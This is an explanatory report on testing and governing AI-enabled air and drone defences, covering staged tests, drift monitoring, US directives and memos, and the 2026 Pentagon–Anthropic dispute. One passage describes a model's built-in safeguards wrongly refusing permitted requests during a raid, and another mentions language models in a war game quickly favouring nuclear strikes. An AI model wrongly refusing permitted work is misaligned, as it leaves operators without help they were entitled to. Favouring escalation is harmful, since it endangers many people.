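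Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Inserting wrong labels, as described earlier, is one way to do this.

The airbase gun hits 18 of its 20 targets. That is enough to pass the test, but the result is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The assignment software might send one interceptor at a threat if given a hit rate of 99% and two if given 68%. Engineers should give it the whole range, or at least a cautious figure, until they have data from more shots.

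### Limited fielding and monitoring

At first, the airbase model only recommends shots, and a person approves each one. Later, the commander allows automatic fire at small drones below 300 metres, over a strip of empty land closed to aircraft. Limited use can reveal problems that develop over weeks, such as dirty lenses or a crew that has stopped checking the labels. It also makes a mistake less likely to kill anyone while the army is still learning.

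A posting with few engagements provides little evidence of how reliable the system is. If the base faces four drones in three months and stops them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 53%. The commander should therefore count real engagements as well as days without an accident, and give the system one new permission at a time. Success over the empty strip is weak evidence that automatic fire will work near the runway, where the model will encounter different objects.

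Monitoring continues after the system enters full service because performance can drift as the weather, the enemy or the system's use moves away from the conditions in the training data. Software can compare recent sensor data with the training data and raise a warning when they no longer match. Staff can also track false alarms. If the base averages two a month, chance alone would produce eight or more in only about one month in 900, so a month with eight should trigger an investigation.

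Missed drones are harder to count because a drone that photographs the base and leaves may never appear in anyone's records. An enemy may also disguise a drone so that its data looks normal. Regular surprise flights by the army's own drones would catch some of these failures. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to help detect drift promptly and make it possible to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Programme managers must also set criteria for when a fielded system needs another operational test.

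### Why updates and new tactics reopen earlier stages

Retraining can change any of the numbers in a model, so fixing one error can cause another. Suppose the version trained on storks corrects 60 mistakes on the held-back recordings but makes 15 new ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but all 15 new ones could involve helicopters, so testers need to compare the two versions case by case.

The recordings, the simulated raids and much of the hardware test can run automatically overnight. Shadow mode and live fire take longer, so testers should repeat them only as much as the change justifies. A new display colour may need only a short trial with a crew, but a model that identifies objects differently needs time in shadow mode.

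A new enemy tactic can make old test results irrelevant even when the software hasn't changed. If the enemy switches from propeller drones to jet-propelled ones, thousands of correct answers about propeller drones are almost no evidence of how the software will handle the new type. The army needs recordings of the new drone, a simulation that includes it and probably some live shots. In the meantime, the commander can require approval before the gun fires at anything fast.

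The drawback of staged testing is delay. If a full cycle takes a year and the enemy changes its drones every three months, soldiers will always have a system tested against old threats. This is a strong reason to automate the early stages and keep test ranges and staff ready, but a weaker reason to skip stages, since a hurried fix can introduce new errors.

### What official guidance requires

American testers have two main documents, an advisory guidebook from February 2025 and a binding manual from December 2024 that covers the US missile defence system. The guidebook describes integrating a model in steps, from purely digital simulations to real hardware fed with simulated data, then a prototype and finally near-production equipment. It also says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because no theory predicts how a learned model will behave between the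 tested points. The manual doesn't set a maximum error rate, so each programme has to choose and defend its own.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it covers neither language models that assign interceptors nor assignment policies trained by trial and error. The guidebook also leaves the testing of generative AI to a future edition, so the two documents give the least specific test guidance for some of the least predictable software.

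No replacement for the guidebook seems to have appeared. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, invited testers to help with a second version, but the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has no successor in its entries from February 2025 to April 2026. The Pentagon has instead added documents on related subjects: the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual on testing cyber defences.

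Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover quality, safety, security and assurance (the evidence that a system is fit for use) throughout an AI system's life, according to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. In a later report, the Ministry still called Part 1 of JSP 936 its principal policy framework for AI. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook that helps suppliers follow the rules. The handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle that includes testing, deployment and monitoring, and asks for evidence about the whole system as well as the model. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a related research project.

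*MAA RN 2025/04* (2025), from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, warns that verifying AI differs from verifying ordinary software in ways that may create safety risks that are "difficult to quantify". It considers it impossible for now to prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. For the airbase, engineers could add a simple rule that blocks fire at anything transmitting a civilian code, and they could test that rule exhaustively, which they can't do for the model.

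### Do purchasing reviews check human oversight?

Guidance only helps if the officials buying a system use it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. It traces two hypothetical programs through the documents and reviews required in the planning phase. The first uses AI to combine images, radar data and intercepted signals and recommend targets, with a person making the final decision. The second plans flights without machine learning.

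For each of five concerns, they judged whether official guidance gave a purchasing team explicit, partial or no usable instructions:

| Concern | Rating for the targeting AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific instructions are in supplementary documents |
| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for the origin and labelling of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data and model |
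| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review gate |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting AI, the Pentagon has published principles on accountability and human control, but its core instruction for buying software has no fixed step before development begins for checking that a person will be able to override the system. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the process for AI, with required plans for oversight, retraining and returning to an older version.

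The finding concerns written rules, and a careful team could do more than the rules require. The study used invented programs and stopped at the planning phase, and one author made all the ratings. The study's list of principal documents also omits the December 2024 manual, which requires drift detection and tests of how people work with the AI. Some ratings may therefore be a little harsh. Still, an operational test comes late, when adding a usable stop control may mean redesigning the system. A planning review could catch the omission while it is easy to fix.

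### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests that the armed services mostly run themselves. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported a claim that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

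There is a reasonable case for cutting the overseer. An overseer who asks for the same evidence as the service's own testers adds delay without finding more faults, and cutting the overseer doesn't cancel the tests. GAO, Congress's auditor, agrees in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes.

But the auditors also found that the office had less capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, adds that Hegseth ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. AI makes those gaps more serious because frequent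 model updates create more testing to oversee.

According to GAO, authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then partly recovered to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and almost four in January 2026. There would have been almost six if the list had stayed at 265, so some of the relief came from overseeing fewer programmes.

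The auditors' evidence comes largely from staff, who have an interest in defending their office, and includes no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Such a case could take years to appear. Operational tests exposed the mislabelling in Patriot software before the 2003 war, a precedent useful to both sides. Independent testers are needed to find such faults, but somebody also has to act on their reports.

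### The memo on the "risk of inaction"

Pressure for speed grew in 2026. In January, the Pentagon's AI strategy called for removing barriers and updating models rapidly, but also for continuous testing, according to *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a memo dated 5 November, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's drone defences. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, links the memo to a surge in unauthorised drone flights over US bases.

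The best argument for the memo is that officials face lopsided incentives. They will face an investigation if they approve a weapon that shoots down a friendly helicopter, but they may never hear about the lives a delayed weapon could have saved. A written record of refusals, such as those soldiers alleged at Port Shuaiba, would help investigators and might make officials think harder before refusing a request.

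The danger is that officials will record the risks of waiting but not of acting too soon. An official who holds back the airbase gun because the model confuses helicopters with drones has good reason to, but must still report a risk of inaction. Repeated reports could push officials to approve equipment before testers have finished. However, nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the memo waives any tests. The memo covers approvals to buy, field and use equipment, and still requires legal reviews. Much of that equipment, such as hand-held jammers, may need no AI.

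Whether more testing is worth the delay depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose six more months of tests would cut the chance of shooting down a helicopter with eight people aboard from 10% to 2%, but drones the gun could have stopped would kill three people in the meantime. The tests would save 0.64 lives on average, fewer than the three lost during the delay. If the aircraft at risk were an airliner carrying 150 people, the tests would save 12 lives on average.

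The army can often field the gun early and continue testing it, while requiring approval for each shot. This would protect the base from single drones, though probably not from a large raid. Officials could also record estimates of the risk of acting and the risk of waiting side by side, so that commanders see both before they decide.

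## Who decides how far AI may go: government rules and supplier terms

Tests can estimate how often an automated weapon makes mistakes, but somebody has to decide whether it is reliable enough to fire without a person's approval. In the United States, the Pentagon mostly decides this under its own policy. In 2026 it was also in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over whether suppliers may limit how the military uses their models.

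### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. A commander who checks that only enemy drones fly over a strip of coast, then switches on an automatic gun there for two hours, may have exercised enough judgment. Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control".

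The U.S. directive on autonomous weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. It generally requires three top officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The officials check that the weapon has a legal review and a test plan, that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

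Under the directive, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. If a crew picks out four drones on a screen and the software only times the shots, the weapon is "semi-autonomous" and needs no senior review. If the crew tells the software to fire at any drone of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because the crew has chosen a type of target rather than a specific group of targets.

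### Why interception gets an exemption

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, including defences against attacks that are very fast or very large. To qualify, the weapon must protect a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle. It must fire at equipment rather than people, and an operator must be able to stop it. The launcher can be some distance from the base if a network connects them. Applied to a few imagined systems, the rules work roughly like this:

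| System | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun fires at missiles while an officer watches | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
| Laser shoots down drones over a barracks; an operator can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a base |
| The same laser, but nobody can stop it | Yes | No supervision |
| Interceptor drone homes in on a target its operator selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
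| Drone finds and attacks enemy launchers by itself | Yes | Attack, not local defence |
| Automatic interceptors protect a whole country | Probably | "Local defense" is unlikely to stretch that far |

The exemption waives only the senior review. The weapon still needs realistic tests, a legal review and trained operators, and commanders may not use it for purposes outside the exemption without approval.

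There are good reasons to treat interception more leniently than attack. Officials can usually delay an attack to check the target again, as they could have in Minab, but an incoming missile will hit within minutes or seconds. The missile's approach also shows that it is a threat, while software that searches a town for launchers has to tell military trucks from civilian ones. Interception can also justify a lower firing threshold because most targets of automatic defences have nobody on board. A mistaken shot would usually destroy a machine, whereas a miss could kill a ship's crew.

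These reasons are weaker when crewed aircraft are in the same airspace. A Patriot battery defending troops, like those that shot down two friendly jets in 2003, could plausibly qualify for the exemption today. The directive doesn't explain how the limit applies to an aircraft with a crew, and it leaves the definition of "materiel", its word for equipment, to a separate Pentagon dictionary. The exemption also relies on a supervisor to stop mistakes, but it covers mass attacks, when the supervisor has the least time to do so.

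The Pentagon has since sped up approvals for counter-drone equipment. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It allows interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk. It also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This restriction is sensible for a jammer that another service has already checked, but its effect on a learned model depends largely on whether officials treat retraining as a material change. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use the equipment.

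### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. The Pentagon didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy. A new chapter says current systems have a human in the loop, meaning a person initiates each action. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It also says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

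The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide any.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That could be true now, since the new chapter describes the future. But Phalanx guns can already select and fire at targets by themselves, so the statement is true only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI. The doctrine mainly concerns attacks, and its new chapter would extend to them an arrangement that air defences have used for decades. The case for exempting air defences doesn't automatically apply to attacks,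 because many attacks involve people on the ground and leave time to check the target again.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to renew, update or cancel its directives only once every ten years.

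No updated directive seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, so outsiders can't tell whether the exemption for defences has changed.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition, so the memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, writes in his contribution to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that people already expected an update to the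 directive and that its value depends on its content.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the update cover software as well as weapons. In a networked defence, a program in a command post might choose the targets and order several launchers to fire, and officials who think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile might overlook it. CSIS would include any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands other weapons. This fits the directive's test, which depends on what the person does, not what the weapon is made of. But CSIS also suggests covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a decision-support system that only ranks targets for a person. Officials would need to choose between the two definitions.

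The update will make little difference if programme staff don't follow it. In a 2021 memo, the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI, including monitoring systems in use. According to KJZZ, when government auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements did not align with these principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. This may be partly because some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

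### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the 30 November memo gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander, and the command until 1 October 2027 to begin operating.

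It isn't clear how much the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation by law. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and special powers over budgets and purchases may need new legislation. The November memo includes a plan in case Congress doesn't act, under which the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

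The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means spending less on weapons than the enemy loses to them. As Vincent quotes it, the mission does not cover when a person must approve a shot, so Directive 3000.09 would still govern that. A Senate bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational tests. This could shorten the wait for new interceptors, but the organisation responsible for fielding autonomous weapons quickly would also help judge whether they were ready.

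### Other governments and nuclear weapons

Other governments' official positions also leave room for automatic air defence. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. Like the American wording, it doesn't require approval of every shot. At the United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. The ban would therefore not cover a missile defence that its operators can stop. Russia has long argued at the talks that existing law is sufficient. Israel, which depends on Iron Dome, has also resisted a new treaty.

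These diplomatic positions are poor evidence of what each army does. CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine and uses this to argue that the United States should start experimenting now. But CSIS also states in the same paper that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. This more cautious claim still supports experimenting, but it is a weaker reason to rush weapons into service.

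Governments have been more willing to make commitments about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. In February 2026 the Pentagon told reporters that it still required a human in the loop for every decision about using nuclear weapons.

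This commitment doesn't cover interceptors or the software that warns of an attack. An AI system could raise a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1983 without anyone breaking the commitment, and a president might have only minutes to question the alarm. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, told reporters that having a person in the process isn't enough, because AI could influence what that person decides. The Inquirer mentions a war game at King's College London in which leading language models quickly favoured nuclear strikes. The models were playing leaders in a game, so the result is weak evidence of how officers would respond to a real warning system, but it is a good reason not to ask such a model for a recommendation.

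### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reported.

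UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the Geneva conference works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want.

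The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable, and restricting the rest. A gun that fires only at missiles would avoid the first ban, but it might fall under the second if it relied on a learned model, because testers can't try every case. For air defence, the definition of "unpredictable" could therefore matter as much as whether the rules are legally binding. A definition based on measured error rates in a limited area would allow more defences than one that required engineers to explain every decision.

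### The missile question that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, was the first major AI company to agree to work on secret US military networks, in late 2024. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the Pentagon's AI work that August and decided that the terms were too restrictive.

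During the negotiations, Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use Claude to stop a missile heading for the United States. Accounts of the question and the answer differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025, while a defence official quoted in the Inquirer placed it in January. Michael gave his version on a podcast, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

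| Who gave the account | Threat | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration (Albergotti) | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| People familiar with Anthropic's view (Albergotti) | The same | Missile defence would be an exception to the ban |
| A defence official (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | An intercontinental missile | Call us and we'd work it out |
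| Michael (SecurityWeek) | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to respond | "We'll give you an exception for that" |

Anthropic called the claim that Amodei told officials to seek permission "patently false". A spokesman said that every version of the contract Anthropic proposed would have let its models support missile defence. This fits Michael's recollection that Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and then one for a drone swarm. Amodei could still have suggested a phone call earlier. But by the end of the talks, the two sides disagreed about whether a list of exceptions was good enough, not about whether Anthropic would allow missile defence.

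If Amodei did suggest a call, it was a bad answer. Ninety seconds is barely enough for a crew to identify a missile and fire. Even during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, no commander should have to spend time trying to reach a company executive.

The question also assumes that Claude could help stop the missile, which neither side has publicly shown. Conventional software would suit those 90 seconds better than a language model, so the hypothetical is more useful for testing who has authority than for describing a likely use.

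### The ultimatum, the courts and the new suppliers

The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and on 24 February 2026 it gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. Officials said that if Anthropic refused, they might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to supply its technology, and might label it a "supply chain risk". Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that the company endangered it, according to Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*.

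Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, under a rule meant to keep foreign adversaries from harming national security systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan that threatening to use the rule against an American company over such a disagreement was "quite escalatory and unprecedented".

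Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In September, Michael said there were two cases because the Pentagon had designated the company under two laws. A federal court in northern California had ruled on one, and he accused Anthropic of choosing that court because it expected a friendly hearing, which suggests that the Pentagon lost there. The other case was before a federal appeals court in Washington. Michael expected a decision within a month or two and said the designation still applied because that court had not suspended it, Vincent reported. Michael's account gives only one side and dates from 10 September.

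Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by early March. More than 330 staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he would seek the same two limits in talks about secret work, Nolan reported. By September most of the Pentagon's secret work with Claude had moved to other suppliers, including all the work in Maven. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it, and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He has an interest in presenting the change as a success, and he gave no test results.

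### Why a commander cannot depend on a supplier's consent

Michael's best argument is that nobody can list every future use in advance. "I can't predict for the next 20 years," he said of what the military might do with AI. A contract that allows missile defence but not other autonomous weapons may leave officers arguing about whether it covers a drone that could be a decoy or an attacker, or a strike on the launcher before it fires again. Elected governments are also accountable for military decisions in a way that companies aren't.

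Suppliers can limit a model's use through the model itself as well as by contract. Anthropic also builds safeguards into Claude, Nolan reports, so a model could refuse a task that the contract permits. If a model wrongly refused one request in 200, a raid that required 100 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. A written exception would not fix this unless the company also adjusted the model and the military tested it.

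The June memorandum addresses some of these fears. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That is a reasonable condition for any air defence. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't state that directly, and a company that openly refuses a use before signing is different from one that switches off a system during a war.

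CSIS goes further and argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its drones, as it owns its nuclear weapons, so that no chief executive can interfere. Private companies would still build it. Ownership would help with conventional tracking and assignment software, but it would be harder with the largest language models, which companies develop for many customers and replace every few months.

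The Pentagon did not need to blacklist Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Inquirer that the obvious solution was to cancel the contract. A buyer that finds a supplier's terms unsuitable can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon has now largely done.

### Why a maker might refuse

Amodei argued that today's leading models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and can't match the judgment of trained troops. A company sees how its model behaves in millions of conversations and thousands of tests, so it may know about failures that a military customer hasn't seen yet. If a manufacturer knew that a missile's fuse failed in the cold, people would expect it to tell buyers, and possibly to refuse to sell the missile for Arctic use.

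But reliability depends on the task. A model that can't be trusted to pick out fighters in a crowd may still be reliable enough to help defend an empty stretch of sea. Michael gave the example of a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones, and asked who could oppose it. If an operator could stop the laser, the Pentagon's rules would already exempt it from senior review, so the obstacle would be a supplier's terms. Anthropic's offer of a general exception for missile defence "and similar uses" suggests that it also saw a difference between defences and other weapons, though the two sides could have disagreed about what "similar" covered.

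The company also lacks the secret radar data and combat records that would show how a model performs inside a real air defence. Its knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to make it disclose failures and take part in testing than to give it the final decision. The military could require each supplier to list known weaknesses for a particular use, then have independent testers check the list. A company that still thought the use too dangerous could decline the work.

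The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in deploying autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon would not write limits on either into its contract with Anthropic. Michael explained on the podcast that he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". His remarks suggest that the Pentagon wanted to keep open the option of using autonomous weapons.

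"All lawful purposes" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not an act of Congress, and it permits autonomous weapons that pass review. The Pentagon can rewrite it or waive the review. A supplier that accepts the phrase agrees to whatever the rules later allow, including after the update that Trump ordered.

### The case for letting legislatures decide

A third view, which Albergotti cites from the legal publication Lawfare, is that Congress should set the rules instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling" between a defense secretary and a chief executive. Nguyen agrees that the authority belongs with Congress and wants it to write the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law, along with requirements for testing and accountability. Horowitz supports the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that people will trust this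 White House to apply it, which is one reason he wants Congress to keep paying attention.

Legislation would apply the same limits to every supplier, whereas a restriction in one company's contract has little effect if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a competitor. A law would also last longer than a policy that officials can revise every year. And companies could accept military work knowing that the limits came from public debate.

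The main objection to legislation is that enemy drones can change within months, while Congress may take a year or more to pass a law. A statute that fixed a maximum error rate or listed permitted algorithms would soon be out of date and could leave a base undefended against a new kind of attack. Congress could avoid this by legislating on matters that change slowly: who must approve an autonomous weapon, who tests it independently, and how soon the Pentagon must report a waiver or a mistaken shootdown. It could keep the exemption for supervised missile defence but require extra checks where crewed aircraft fly. Commanders would still set firing thresholds and decide when to switch a system on.
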